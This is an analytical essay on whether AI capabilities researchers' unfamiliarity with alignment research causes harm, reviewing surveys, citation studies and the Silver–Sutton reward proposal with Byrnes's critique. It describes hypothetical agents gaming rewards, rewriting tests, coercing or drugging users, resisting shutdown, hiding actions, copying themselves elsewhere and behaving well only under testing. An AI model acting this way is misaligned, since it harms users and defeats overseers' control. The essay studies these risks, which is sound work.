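# Does it cost anything that AI capabilities researchers do not know the alignment literature?

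## The question, and how unfamiliar capabilities researchers are with alignment work

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research aims to build systems that can do more, such as write longer programs, prove harder theorems or work for hours without help. The two fields share employers, methods and some of their people. Yet many capabilities researchers have read little of the alignment literature, which consists of papers, reports and forum posts written since about 2000.

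People disagree about whether this does any harm. Some say that the literature contains results developers could use, and that developers keep repeating flaws others have already described. Others reply that the literature mostly describes problems, so a developer who never reads it loses little. There is also a case for independent rediscovery, which means reaching a result already in the literature without having learned it from there, directly or indirectly. A finding that two groups reach separately may deserve more trust. Everyone in this dispute assumes that capabilities researchers are unfamiliar with alignment work, an empirical claim that only a handful of studies address.

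### Two groups with a blurred border

Capabilities researchers work mainly on making AI systems able to do more, while alignment researchers work mainly on making those systems behave as intended. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes security, misuse and reliability. Much of the available data covers safety as a whole.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an alignment research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics nevertheless dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, according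 to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Alignment researchers meanwhile built their own training programmes, funding sources and publishing channels, in part because peer review was too slow for people who expected human-level AI within a few years. A machine learning researcher who reads only conference papers would miss much of what they wrote.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that only about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold.

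Capabilities and alignment researchers have never been sharply separate groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ both. Ilya Sutskever, best known for making neural networks more capable, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. His co-lead, Jan Leike, went on to head the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, all co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Co-writing such a paper does not prove that someone knows the technical alignment literature, but it does make a job title a poor guide to what they have read. The question here is about researchers who spend most of their working time on capabilities and have had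 no particular occasion to learn about alignment results, whether from papers or from colleagues.

### What there is to know

A usable result is something a developer can act on: a training method, a test, or a demonstration that an obvious fix fails. A problem statement describes a way AI systems could go wrong but includes no working remedy. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the alignment literature consists of usable results and how much consists of problem statements. Three ideas come up so often in this disagreement that they need explaining first.

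In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same question, such as how to treat a mild burn, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give even odds and a two-point lead gives A an 88% chance. They then train the language model to write answers that score high. The score is a proxy for what people want and can differ from it. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score and the model learns sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them.

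Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Suppose developers reward a coding model for every test its program passes. The model can write a correct program, or it can rewrite the tests so that they always pass, and it gets the full reward either way. Reward hacking is an old idea. It is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits with turning philosophical concerns into a technical research agenda.

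In goal misgeneralization, a trained system in a new situation pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This can happen even when the objective is sound. For example, an agent might be trained on a video game in which it must reach a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels. An agent that learned to run to the right would score exactly as well in training as one that learned to fetch the coin, so nobody could tell them apart until the coin was moved.

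Research on reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can either warn about the problem or give developers something they can use. Saying that models may game their tests only states the problem. A set of programming tasks with a planted shortcut, which shows whether a model cheats, is a test that a developer could run immediately. An experiment in which developers punish the cheating they can see, and the model learns to cheat undetected, would show that an obvious fix fails.

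### When unfamiliarity costs something

That a capabilities researcher has never read a certain paper is not yet a loss to anyone. Four conditions must all hold:

1. A usable result existed before someone needed it.
2. Those who needed it did not know it and did not reach it in time by another route.
3. They would have used it had they known.
4. The loss they would have avoided exceeds the cost of reading, including any loss of independent judgement.

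Suppose a company discovers after release that its coding model rewrites tests. Reading the alignment literature would not have helped if the first good detection method came out a month later, if an engineer had already thought of the same check, or if the team's software already included it. It would have made no difference either if the team knew the method but released the model anyway, because a competitor was about to ship or nobody believed the warning. Reading also takes time, and since nobody knows in advance which paper will matter, finding a useful one means spending hours on others that aren't. And a person who has absorbed how others frame a problem may stop looking for a different approach.

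The probabilities of the conditions multiply. Let p be the probability that a usable result existed in time, q the probability that the developers lacked it and would not have got it another way, and u the probability that they would have used it, each conditional on the ones before. If L is the loss avoided and C is the value of the time spent reading, unfamiliarity is harmful on balance when p × q × u × L exceeds C. If each probability is one half, as an illustration, the product is one eighth, and reading would have made no difference in seven cases out of eight. Even a very high rate of unfamiliarity is therefore weak evidence of harm, because it is only one of the things that determine q. But L may be enormous. Somebody who thinks a flawed system could cause a catastrophe will find a small chance of avoiding it worth many weeks of reading, while somebody who expects a product bug that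 is patched the following week will not.

### Field's survey

Surveys can show at most whether researchers know something, and only one covered alignment concepts in any detail. For that survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Field also included around 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers of a Cambridge fellowship programme. Of the respondents, 66% were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry, 9% were safety researchers and 8% did other work.

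Those shares, which Field gives to one decimal place, match whole numbers of people if 86 answered (57, 14, 8 and 7), but not if all 111 did. This suggests that respondents who dropped out partway never answered the career question. If so, the survey had fourteen respondents from industry, and Field did not ask whether any of them worked at a company that builds the most advanced models.

Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. Four terms came from the alignment literature: the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should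 pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The other four came from machine learning courses. Field chose both sets to range from common to specialised terms.

| Term | Academics who had never heard of it or only heard of it | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
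| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

The table is a safer source for this survey's numbers than the abstract, where Field writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Since 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it is therefore 37% plus those who chose "heard of it". The corrected finding is less dramatic but still substantial, because seven in ten academics knew at most the name of an idea that alignment researchers regard as elementary.

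The ratings measure knowledge of vocabulary, which can differ widely from competence, as the machine learning half of the table shows. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, which is roughly what everyone who trains a neural network does, but 43% of these respondents had at most heard the phrase. Similarly, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, so some of them evidently held a version of the idea without knowing its name.

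The choice of terms matters even more for judging whether unfamiliarity with the alignment literature does harm. Of the alignment terms, only scalable oversight names a family of methods that a developer could have applied. Instrumental convergence is a prediction about how agents behave, and coherent extrapolated volition is a philosophical proposal about what they should aim at. Field did not include RLHF or reward hacking, which a person who trains language models might know from daily practice. A respondent could therefore fail the alignment half of the test and still know most of what is usable in the field, or pass it without knowing any of that material.

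The sample probably has errors in both directions. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer, which would make the profession look better informed than it is. The safety researchers in the sample also raise the overall figures, so the figures for academics are a better guide. Fourteen people are too few to show how well informed researchers in industry are.

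Field also concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and it would arise just as easily if people who were already worried sought out the research. The sample also includes safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about the risks, and this strengthens the correlation.

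Field's reading experiment could have separated these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell summarising fears about alignment, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario *Situational Awareness*, or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards greater concern, but too little to establish that the texts had any effect, and the contrasting texts produced much the same response. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

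The null result shows only that a text that takes less than five minutes to read does not noticeably change an expert's opinion of AI risk. Field did not measure whether anyone would train or test a model differently, and the texts contained little that would help them do so. The only text about a protective technique, judging by its headline, was the baseline, *A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI*.

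### Before and after Field

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates chose 92 of them at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates reports on the website *Interviews* that 76% had heard of AI safety in some capacity and 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, 67% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The questions and samples differ too much to calculate a change from these figures, though a rise would not be surprising given how much public attention language models drew in between.

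The interviews give better evidence on whether researchers would use what they learned. Some of those who rejected the argument for alignment risk expected developers to solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or expected testing to catch them. Someone who believes that has no reason to search the alignment literature, and may not act on it even if given it. Of 55 interviewees with a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the uninterested wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems. Problem statements had not interested these people, who wanted usable results, or at least evidence.

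When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. That is a good deal more than Field's short texts achieved, perhaps because a personal conversation in which people can object works better than a page of prose. But participants were reporting on themselves to their interviewer, and there was no comparison group, so the 15% is best read as a rough upper bound on the effect of one conversation.

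No survey published since Field's appears to have repeated the familiarity question. The largest recent one, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), covers worries instead. They invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, 4.0% gave an answer that the team classed under alignment and control, and 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. The low figures make it likely that few of these researchers have a personal reason to seek out the alignment literature. They don't measure how many already know it, since a researcher can know it thoroughly and still worry more about fraud.

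O'Donovan and colleagues also drew 77% of their respondents from universities and research organisations, much as Field relied on academics, and some evidence suggests that academics do not represent the staff of leading AI companies well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, of whom seven worked at such companies and four had done so previously. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in capabilities. The participants were unusually interested in the subject, since the interviewers found them partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly through an alignment training programme,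 and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk. These interviews also covered opinions, not reading. But if company staff hold different views about where AI is heading, there is no good reason to assume that they know as little about alignment as the professors and doctoral students in Field's table. They may know more, since alignment teams work in the same buildings, or less, since they are busy.

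### Co-authors and citations

Publication records offer a way to check familiarity without relying on self-reports, because researchers who know each other's work might write together or cite one another. Nobody seems to have run this check on capabilities and alignment researchers, although the study that is easiest to find looks at first like such a check.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a list of keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field, significantly more than in networks with shuffled labels. This shows a gap between two groups that both study the harms of AI. The filter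 removed papers on capabilities, so the 83.1% figure doesn't measure how far alignment researchers are from the people who build more capable systems.

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because a citation is a noisy sign of intellectual influence. That is reasonable for a study of collaboration, but co-authorship is far too strict a measure of familiarity, since anyone can know a paper well without having worked with its authors.

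Knowledge might also spread without anyone reading papers, because people take what they know with them when they change jobs. A smaller project, *What holds AI safety together?*, gives a hint of this. Social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, covering 1,815 people at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated with outsiders less than universities did. People with several affiliations, most of whom had changed employers in mid-career, made up under 10% of the network but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people runs through a given person. However, the students chose the papers by hand, largely from reading lists that safety researchers regard as canonical, and they have no network of capabilities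 papers for comparison.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a source of data on technology research, counted about 30,000 safety-related articles published between 2017 and 2022, some 2% of all AI research. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average safety article had received 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general. This suggests that safety research is read, but it doesn't show whether capabilities researchers read alignment work. ETO's category is broad, with prominent clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, and the average doesn't separate citations by safety researchers from citations by others. If safety researchers mostly cite one another, the average could be high even if almost everyone else ignores their work.

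Capabilities researchers may well cite alignment papers rarely, because most fields favor their own work. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) traces citations from 2015 to 2024 among natural language processing, machine learning and computer vision, which are all part of mainstream AI research. Each community cited its own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if authors had picked their references uniformly from all three, and each pair of communities cited each other less than chance would predict. These communities share methods and often university departments, and few people would call any of them alarmingly ignorant of the others. A count showing that capabilities papers rarely cite alignment papers would therefore suggest something peculiar to alignment only if the gap were much larger than the gaps between these communities.

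## The case that capabilities researchers keep missing usable knowledge

People who think that unfamiliarity with the alignment literature does harm usually argue from cases rather than from surveys or citation counts. In these cases, an eminent researcher publishes a plan for controlling advanced AI, and alignment researchers find a flaw in it that they have discussed for years. The best-documented case is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, so a lack of technical skill would not explain anything they overlooked.

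### A reward that adapts to its user

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and much less from human writing. They want the reward to come from results too, rather than from a person's rating. Someone rating a fitness plan can only favour plans that look good to them, whereas the user's resting heart rate some months later shows whether the plan worked. Sales, exam results, error rates and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as rewards.

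An agent that pursued only one such quantity would make a poor general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that changes with the request. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs the reward as a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken if the user asks to "improve my fitness", or it might be an exam mark if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust the network.

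In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of n measurements, r = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. The agent changes its behaviour to raise r, while a second process changes the weights to raise the user's reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation and count it as a safety advantage. They argue that if an agent started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human alarm would change its reward before it used up the planet's resources. They compare this to people revising a target when they see others gaming it, but concede that it gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in.

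### What the fitness agent could do

Steven Byrnes has worked full-time for years on aligning agents of this kind. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but he objects to the reward.

A step counter records a device's movements, so an agent could raise the count by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could lengthen the user's sleep by drugging them. It could also force the user to exercise endlessly, and prevent them from switching the agent off, since it would then collect no more reward. In each case the reward function works as written, and the user is worse off.

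The user could complain, but a complaint affects the agent only through some recorded signal, such as a rating or a distressed tone of voice. Byrnes points out that the agent could improve this signal too, by pressuring the user or exploiting the way the system records it. He makes the same reply to a footnote in which Silver and Sutton suggest treating human feedback as the agent's one overall objective.

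Byrnes also does not think that adjusting the weights would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest walking programme produces 8,000 recorded steps a day and the paint shaker produces 40,000. With a weight of 1 on steps, the shaker wins by 32,000 points, and with a weight of 0.1 it wins by 3,200. It wins at every weight above zero, and at zero the agent has no reason to encourage walking either. A neural network can do better than a weighted sum, for instance by counting steps only when the heart rate rises with them. That rules out the shaker, but forced exercise would still score well because it raises both. Byrnes claims that every reward function available under the proposal, a set he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", has some flaw like this, so even a very good method of choosing among them will choose a bad one.

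He supports this claim with examples and an offer to find the loophole in any reward function someone writes down, but these don't prove it. Silver and Sutton's proposal also doesn't require a reward function that stays safe forever, only that the weights change before the agent has done much damage with the current ones. A user who finds their tracker on a paint shaker will presumably report the problem.

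Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. Developers train an agent, see it do something silly, edit the reward and train again. When an agent in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* went round in circles collecting points while on fire, its developers could have moved the points. He expects such repairs to keep working and making money until an agent plans well enough to treat the repair as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer, and then the user would see nothing wrong until it was too late.

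Byrnes thinks today's chatbots are misleading here, because they learn mostly by imitating human text and so pick up a good deal of ordinary human decency. An agent that learned almost everything from rewards would not acquire decency this way. It would observe that people help one another and find that information useful, but a reward based on heart rates and exam marks would give it no reason to care.

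### Fixing the reward in place

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the opposite choice in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 proposal for an AI architecture modelled loosely on the brain. His agent has an "intrinsic cost" module that computes its discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low. Discomfort might rise when the battery runs down or the robot overheats, and fall when the agent meets something new or perceives joy in people nearby. LeCun wanted this module to be unchangeable to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

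Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raised much the same objection. An agent that must avoid a flat battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decline to recharge it, and an agent driven by curiosity has a reason to escape people who might bore it. LeCun intends social drives to offset this, but he describes them so briefly that Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He imagined people labelling video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network learning to predict the labels, and engineers freezing that network inside the module. An agent that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin might then score full marks for joy and praise, and zero for pain. The network would never have seen such a scene in training, and an agent searching widely for low-discomfort plans would tend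 to find cases where the network's scores were wrong.

So an error in a fixed reward stays there, while an adjustable reward is one the agent can influence. A designer who knew this would at least have to explain which risk they preferred and why. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, which was not written by LeCun, responds to the criticism by proposing changes to the architecture that might deal with the problems Byrnes raised.

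### What the literature contained, and when

Byrnes writes that alignment researchers basically understood nearly everything in his reply to Silver and Sutton fifteen years before he wrote it, and that the flaws in ideas like theirs were well known by 2011. He cites one paper for that date, Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*.

Dewey does make the general point. A reinforcement learner aims at reward, people want something else, and a sufficiently capable learner will therefore often work against them. His remedy is an agent that starts out uncertain about its goal. *Value learners & wireheading* explains how it works: the agent keeps a probability distribution over utility functions, which are rules that assign a value to each possible course of events, and updates the distribution in the light of what it has seen and done. It then chooses the action a for which

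Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h)

is largest. Here h is a possible history of actions and observations, P(h | a) is the chance of that history if the agent does a, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function in the light of h. A delivery drone might be unsure, for example, whether a customer wants a sandwich at home or at work, and a text message would shift the odds.

Dewey's paper is weaker support than Byrnes's footnote implies. Dewey shows why maximising a reward can go wrong, but he recommends learning the goal from experience, which is closer to Silver and Sutton's position than to Byrnes's. He also leaves the difficult part to the designer, who has to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence of what people want.

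*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) later analysed the flaw specific to an adjustable reward. It works out when an agent still learning its values has a motive to influence what it learns, and describes an "indifferent" agent without that motive. Suppose a user has not decided whether being fit means running ten kilometres or taking a daily walk. An agent rewarded for meeting whichever goal it ends up with has a reason to talk the user into the walk. Armstrong wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally addressed the issue before. If he was right, it can't have been a well-known result in 2011, although people may have discussed it informally.

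By 2025 more relevant work existed, some of it from Silver's own company, DeepMind. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) sorted the ways such agents go wrong and suggested how to remove each source of trouble. Everitt was partly at DeepMind. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, over a single continuous life, which is nearly the arrangement Silver and Sutton sketch. Three of its four authors worked at DeepMind. Byrnes adds that other colleagues of Silver's were studying MONA, a training method meant to discourage long plans that people cannot follow. Byrnes's date was too early, but he was right that relevant work already existed.

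Alignment researchers have sometimes neglected the capabilities literature too. When Tyler (2011) posted a draft abstract of Dewey's paper to a newsgroup, a reader, Curt Welch, asked how anyone could write a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning or any work in the field. The published abstract does mention reinforcement learning.

### Whether Silver and Sutton lacked the knowledge

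Silver and Sutton may have known the relevant work. They cite Bostrom's 2003 paper for the paperclip example, and a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences co-written by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. They also thank Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at DeepMind, for his comments. Nor is the basic idea obscure. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces reward hacking through the story of King Midas.

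On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver brought up the paperclip story himself. He suggested that an agent with the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and an understanding of people's signs of distress, would change course once its paperclips upset them. He also said that he did not want to claim "that we have the answers", and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Silver evidently knew that rewards can go wrong. But he and Sutton don't mention that an agent might tamper with the signs of distress, the kind of problem Armstrong and his co-authors had studied. Silver and Sutton may never have read that work, or they may have thought it too remote for a short chapter about the future of AI.

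Byrnes himself mostly blames a lack of effort. He complains that Silver is not thinking about the problem very hard, and that both men could have spotted the flaws unaided. If so, reading another paper would have done them little good. Measured against the four conditions, the case is good evidence that a relevant result existed, weak evidence that the two men left it out of the chapter because they didn't know about it, and almost no evidence that they would have used it if they had.

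Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered in a thread of his own, but in his talks Sutton has questioned both the aim of alignment and the worry behind it. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a Toronto conference in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. Someone with these views could know the alignment literature thoroughly and still use little of it.

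Readers of Byrnes's post raised technical doubts too. One suggested that AI researchers would find the coercion examples unconvincing, because an agent is too weak to coerce anyone while it is still forming its values. Its attempts would earn bad ratings, so it would learn to avoid them. The reader instead expected the agent to learn some complicated proxy for the reward that stops matching human wishes in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes replied that a chess program may learn early on that losing its queen is bad, yet a strong program still discovers queen sacrifices.

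The analogy is weak in one respect, because a chess program can try a sacrifice millions of times without consequence, whereas a real user would notice the first attempt at coercion. But Silver and Sutton also want agents to have a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the consequences of actions, including the reward. An agent with a good enough world model could work out that coercion would increase its reward without ever trying it. The young agent's weakness delays the problem, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly its ability to plan outgrows its users' ability to notice coercion.

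Another reader replied on Silver's behalf that the sketch is insufficient, but researchers will have time to improve it before any AI can do irreparable harm. A third thought commercial pressure might force a solution, because an agent that fakes its results is a poor product. Byrnes partly agreed. He expected the large AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, a model released that spring, without any new ideas. But he argued that a company can profit from an agent it doesn't understand by withholding the reward until it has checked the results, and that this works only until the agent can seize control of the reward. On his account, developers can fix today's failures without the alignment literature, and nearly all the harm from not knowing it would come later.

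Whether anyone builds these agents therefore matters. A weak passage in Silver and Sutton's book chapter does no harm by itself, but Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as aiming to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Its engineers will have to write an actual reward function, and they will find it much harder to ignore Byrnes's question about what that function measures.

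### Concepts that fitted language models

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the alignment literature's most valuable contribution was a set of concepts. (An ontology here means the basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject.) In the 2010s, machine learning (ML) researchers assumed that a developer gives an agent a goal by setting its reward function. Their framework had no place for telling an AI what to do in plain English, or for situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as whether it is being tested. Alignment researchers used both ideas, and both turned out to describe language models well. ML has since adopted them, though Ngo thinks most ML researchers would still give a confused answer if asked why a model follows instructions.

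Nobody seems to have lost anything by coming late to the idea of plain-language instructions. A developer of game-playing agents in 2016 could not have used the idea even after accepting it, because those agents understood no language. Once models did, developers trained them to follow instructions, with help from alignment researchers. Christiano and Leike co-wrote *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the method. People who worked at the companies put the idea into practice, whether or not their colleagues had read about it.

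Situational awareness is a better candidate. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, it may behave well only in the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A company that took this seriously early could have checked whether its models recognised tests, and made the tests harder to recognise. Ngo does not name a company that released a worse model because the company lacked the concept, and before models could recognise tests there was nothing to measure. The company would probably have gained some months or years of preparation, which could matter a great deal if the ability arrived suddenly.

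Ngo does give one example of a leading capabilities researcher who took up the idea. Ilya Sutskever began to take situational awareness seriously after the alignment researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a talk about it at OpenAI, and Ngo believes this was one of the main reasons he moved into alignment. Sutskever's team then worked on weak-to-strong generalization, testing whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect labels and outperform it. Ngo thought this was unpromising from the start because it stayed within the concepts of machine learning. A commenter who had followed the project recalled that the team kept to those concepts deliberately so that machine learning researchers could contribute, but agreed that it had not worked out.

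Ngo himself thinks alignment researchers should have spent less effort explaining themselves to machine learning researchers. He thinks the translation sometimes damaged the idea, and gives "goal misgeneralization" as an example. The term implies that there is a correct way to generalise from the training data and that the agent has missed it. But in the video game with the coin, nothing in the training levels makes running to the right a mistake. If Ngo is right, a capabilities researcher who learned the term from a conference paper might have got a slightly wrong idea of the problem.

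Ngo's examples are all successes, and he leaves out the alignment concepts that described language models badly. Some of his other remarks suggest that there are several. He regards many of the field's current terms, including "scheming" and "P(doom)", as too vague or confused for clear thinking. He also says that training models to follow instructions made the notion of a persona important, although it fits neither field's conceptual scheme. A persona is a character that a model adopts and that shapes its answers. One commenter dismissed the work on personas as unfalsifiable, while another thought it had guided useful experiments on how models generalise from their training. A capabilities researcher who had adopted the whole alignment vocabulary ten years ago would have learned the concept of situational awareness, but also a number of ideas that Ngo now wants to replace.

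## The case that the literature offers mostly problem statements

Byrnes explains why Silver and Sutton's reward would fail, but in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he admits that he has no good plan for aligning agents of this kind, and claims that nobody else has one either. He has been trying to work out what in the human brain makes most people care about one another, since engineers might then copy it, but he has no answer so far. He also estimates that more than 90% of the people working on the safety of human-level AI study language models instead, so few others are looking for an answer.

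Silver and Sutton could fairly ask what they were supposed to learn from specialists who have no working design of their own. People who think capabilities researchers lose little by not reading the alignment literature argue that it contains few remedies, that nobody can yet check many of its ideas, and that developers will find whatever fixes they need while making their products work.

### What the lists of open problems contain

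Several of the field's best-known papers are lists of unsolved problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (side effects), or shut its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration), or damage an office with a harsh cleaner that worked on factory floors (distributional shift).

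Amodei and colleagues suggest approaches to each problem, including ten for reward hacking. One is to cap the reward. Another is to combine several rewards, which may be harder to game than a single one. A third is to plant "trip wires", weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and a cheating one would exploit. They report no experiments for any of the ten. They describe their ideas on reward hacking and side effects as preliminary, and they expect a full solution to reward hacking to be very difficult.

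Safe exploration had more developed remedies. Engineers could program a robot helicopter to override its learned controller and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Researchers had also written many papers on learning methods that avoid rare disasters, though they had not yet tried some of them on deep neural networks. For distributional shift, one statistical method gives each training example x the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common x was in training and p*(x) is how common it is in the new setting, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This works only if the correct output for each input stays the same and the two settings are fairly similar. But much of this work came from control engineering, statistics and econometrics, so a capabilities researcher could have learned it without reading an alignment paper. The list had no tested remedy for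 the two problems that come from a wrong reward.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues sorted the open problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety here means using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. They explain why each problem matters and suggest research directions, mostly ideas that researchers could try, such as new benchmarks or more varied training data. When they mention existing methods, they often report that these fall short. For instance, software for spotting unusual images could not reliably flag random noise as unusual.

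The most recent and longest of the three lists is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which contains 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about big enough for a dissertation. Seven of the challenges concern the scientific understanding of language models, six the methods for building and releasing them, and five their effects on society. One heading reads "Finetuning Methods Struggle to Assure Alignment and Safety", and most of the others are similarly negative.

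These papers contain few tested remedies, but their purpose is to recruit researchers. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for newcomers looking for a topic, and did not try to survey any area fully. A list of open problems like theirs leaves out the problems already solved, so it is a poor basis for judging the alignment literature as a whole.

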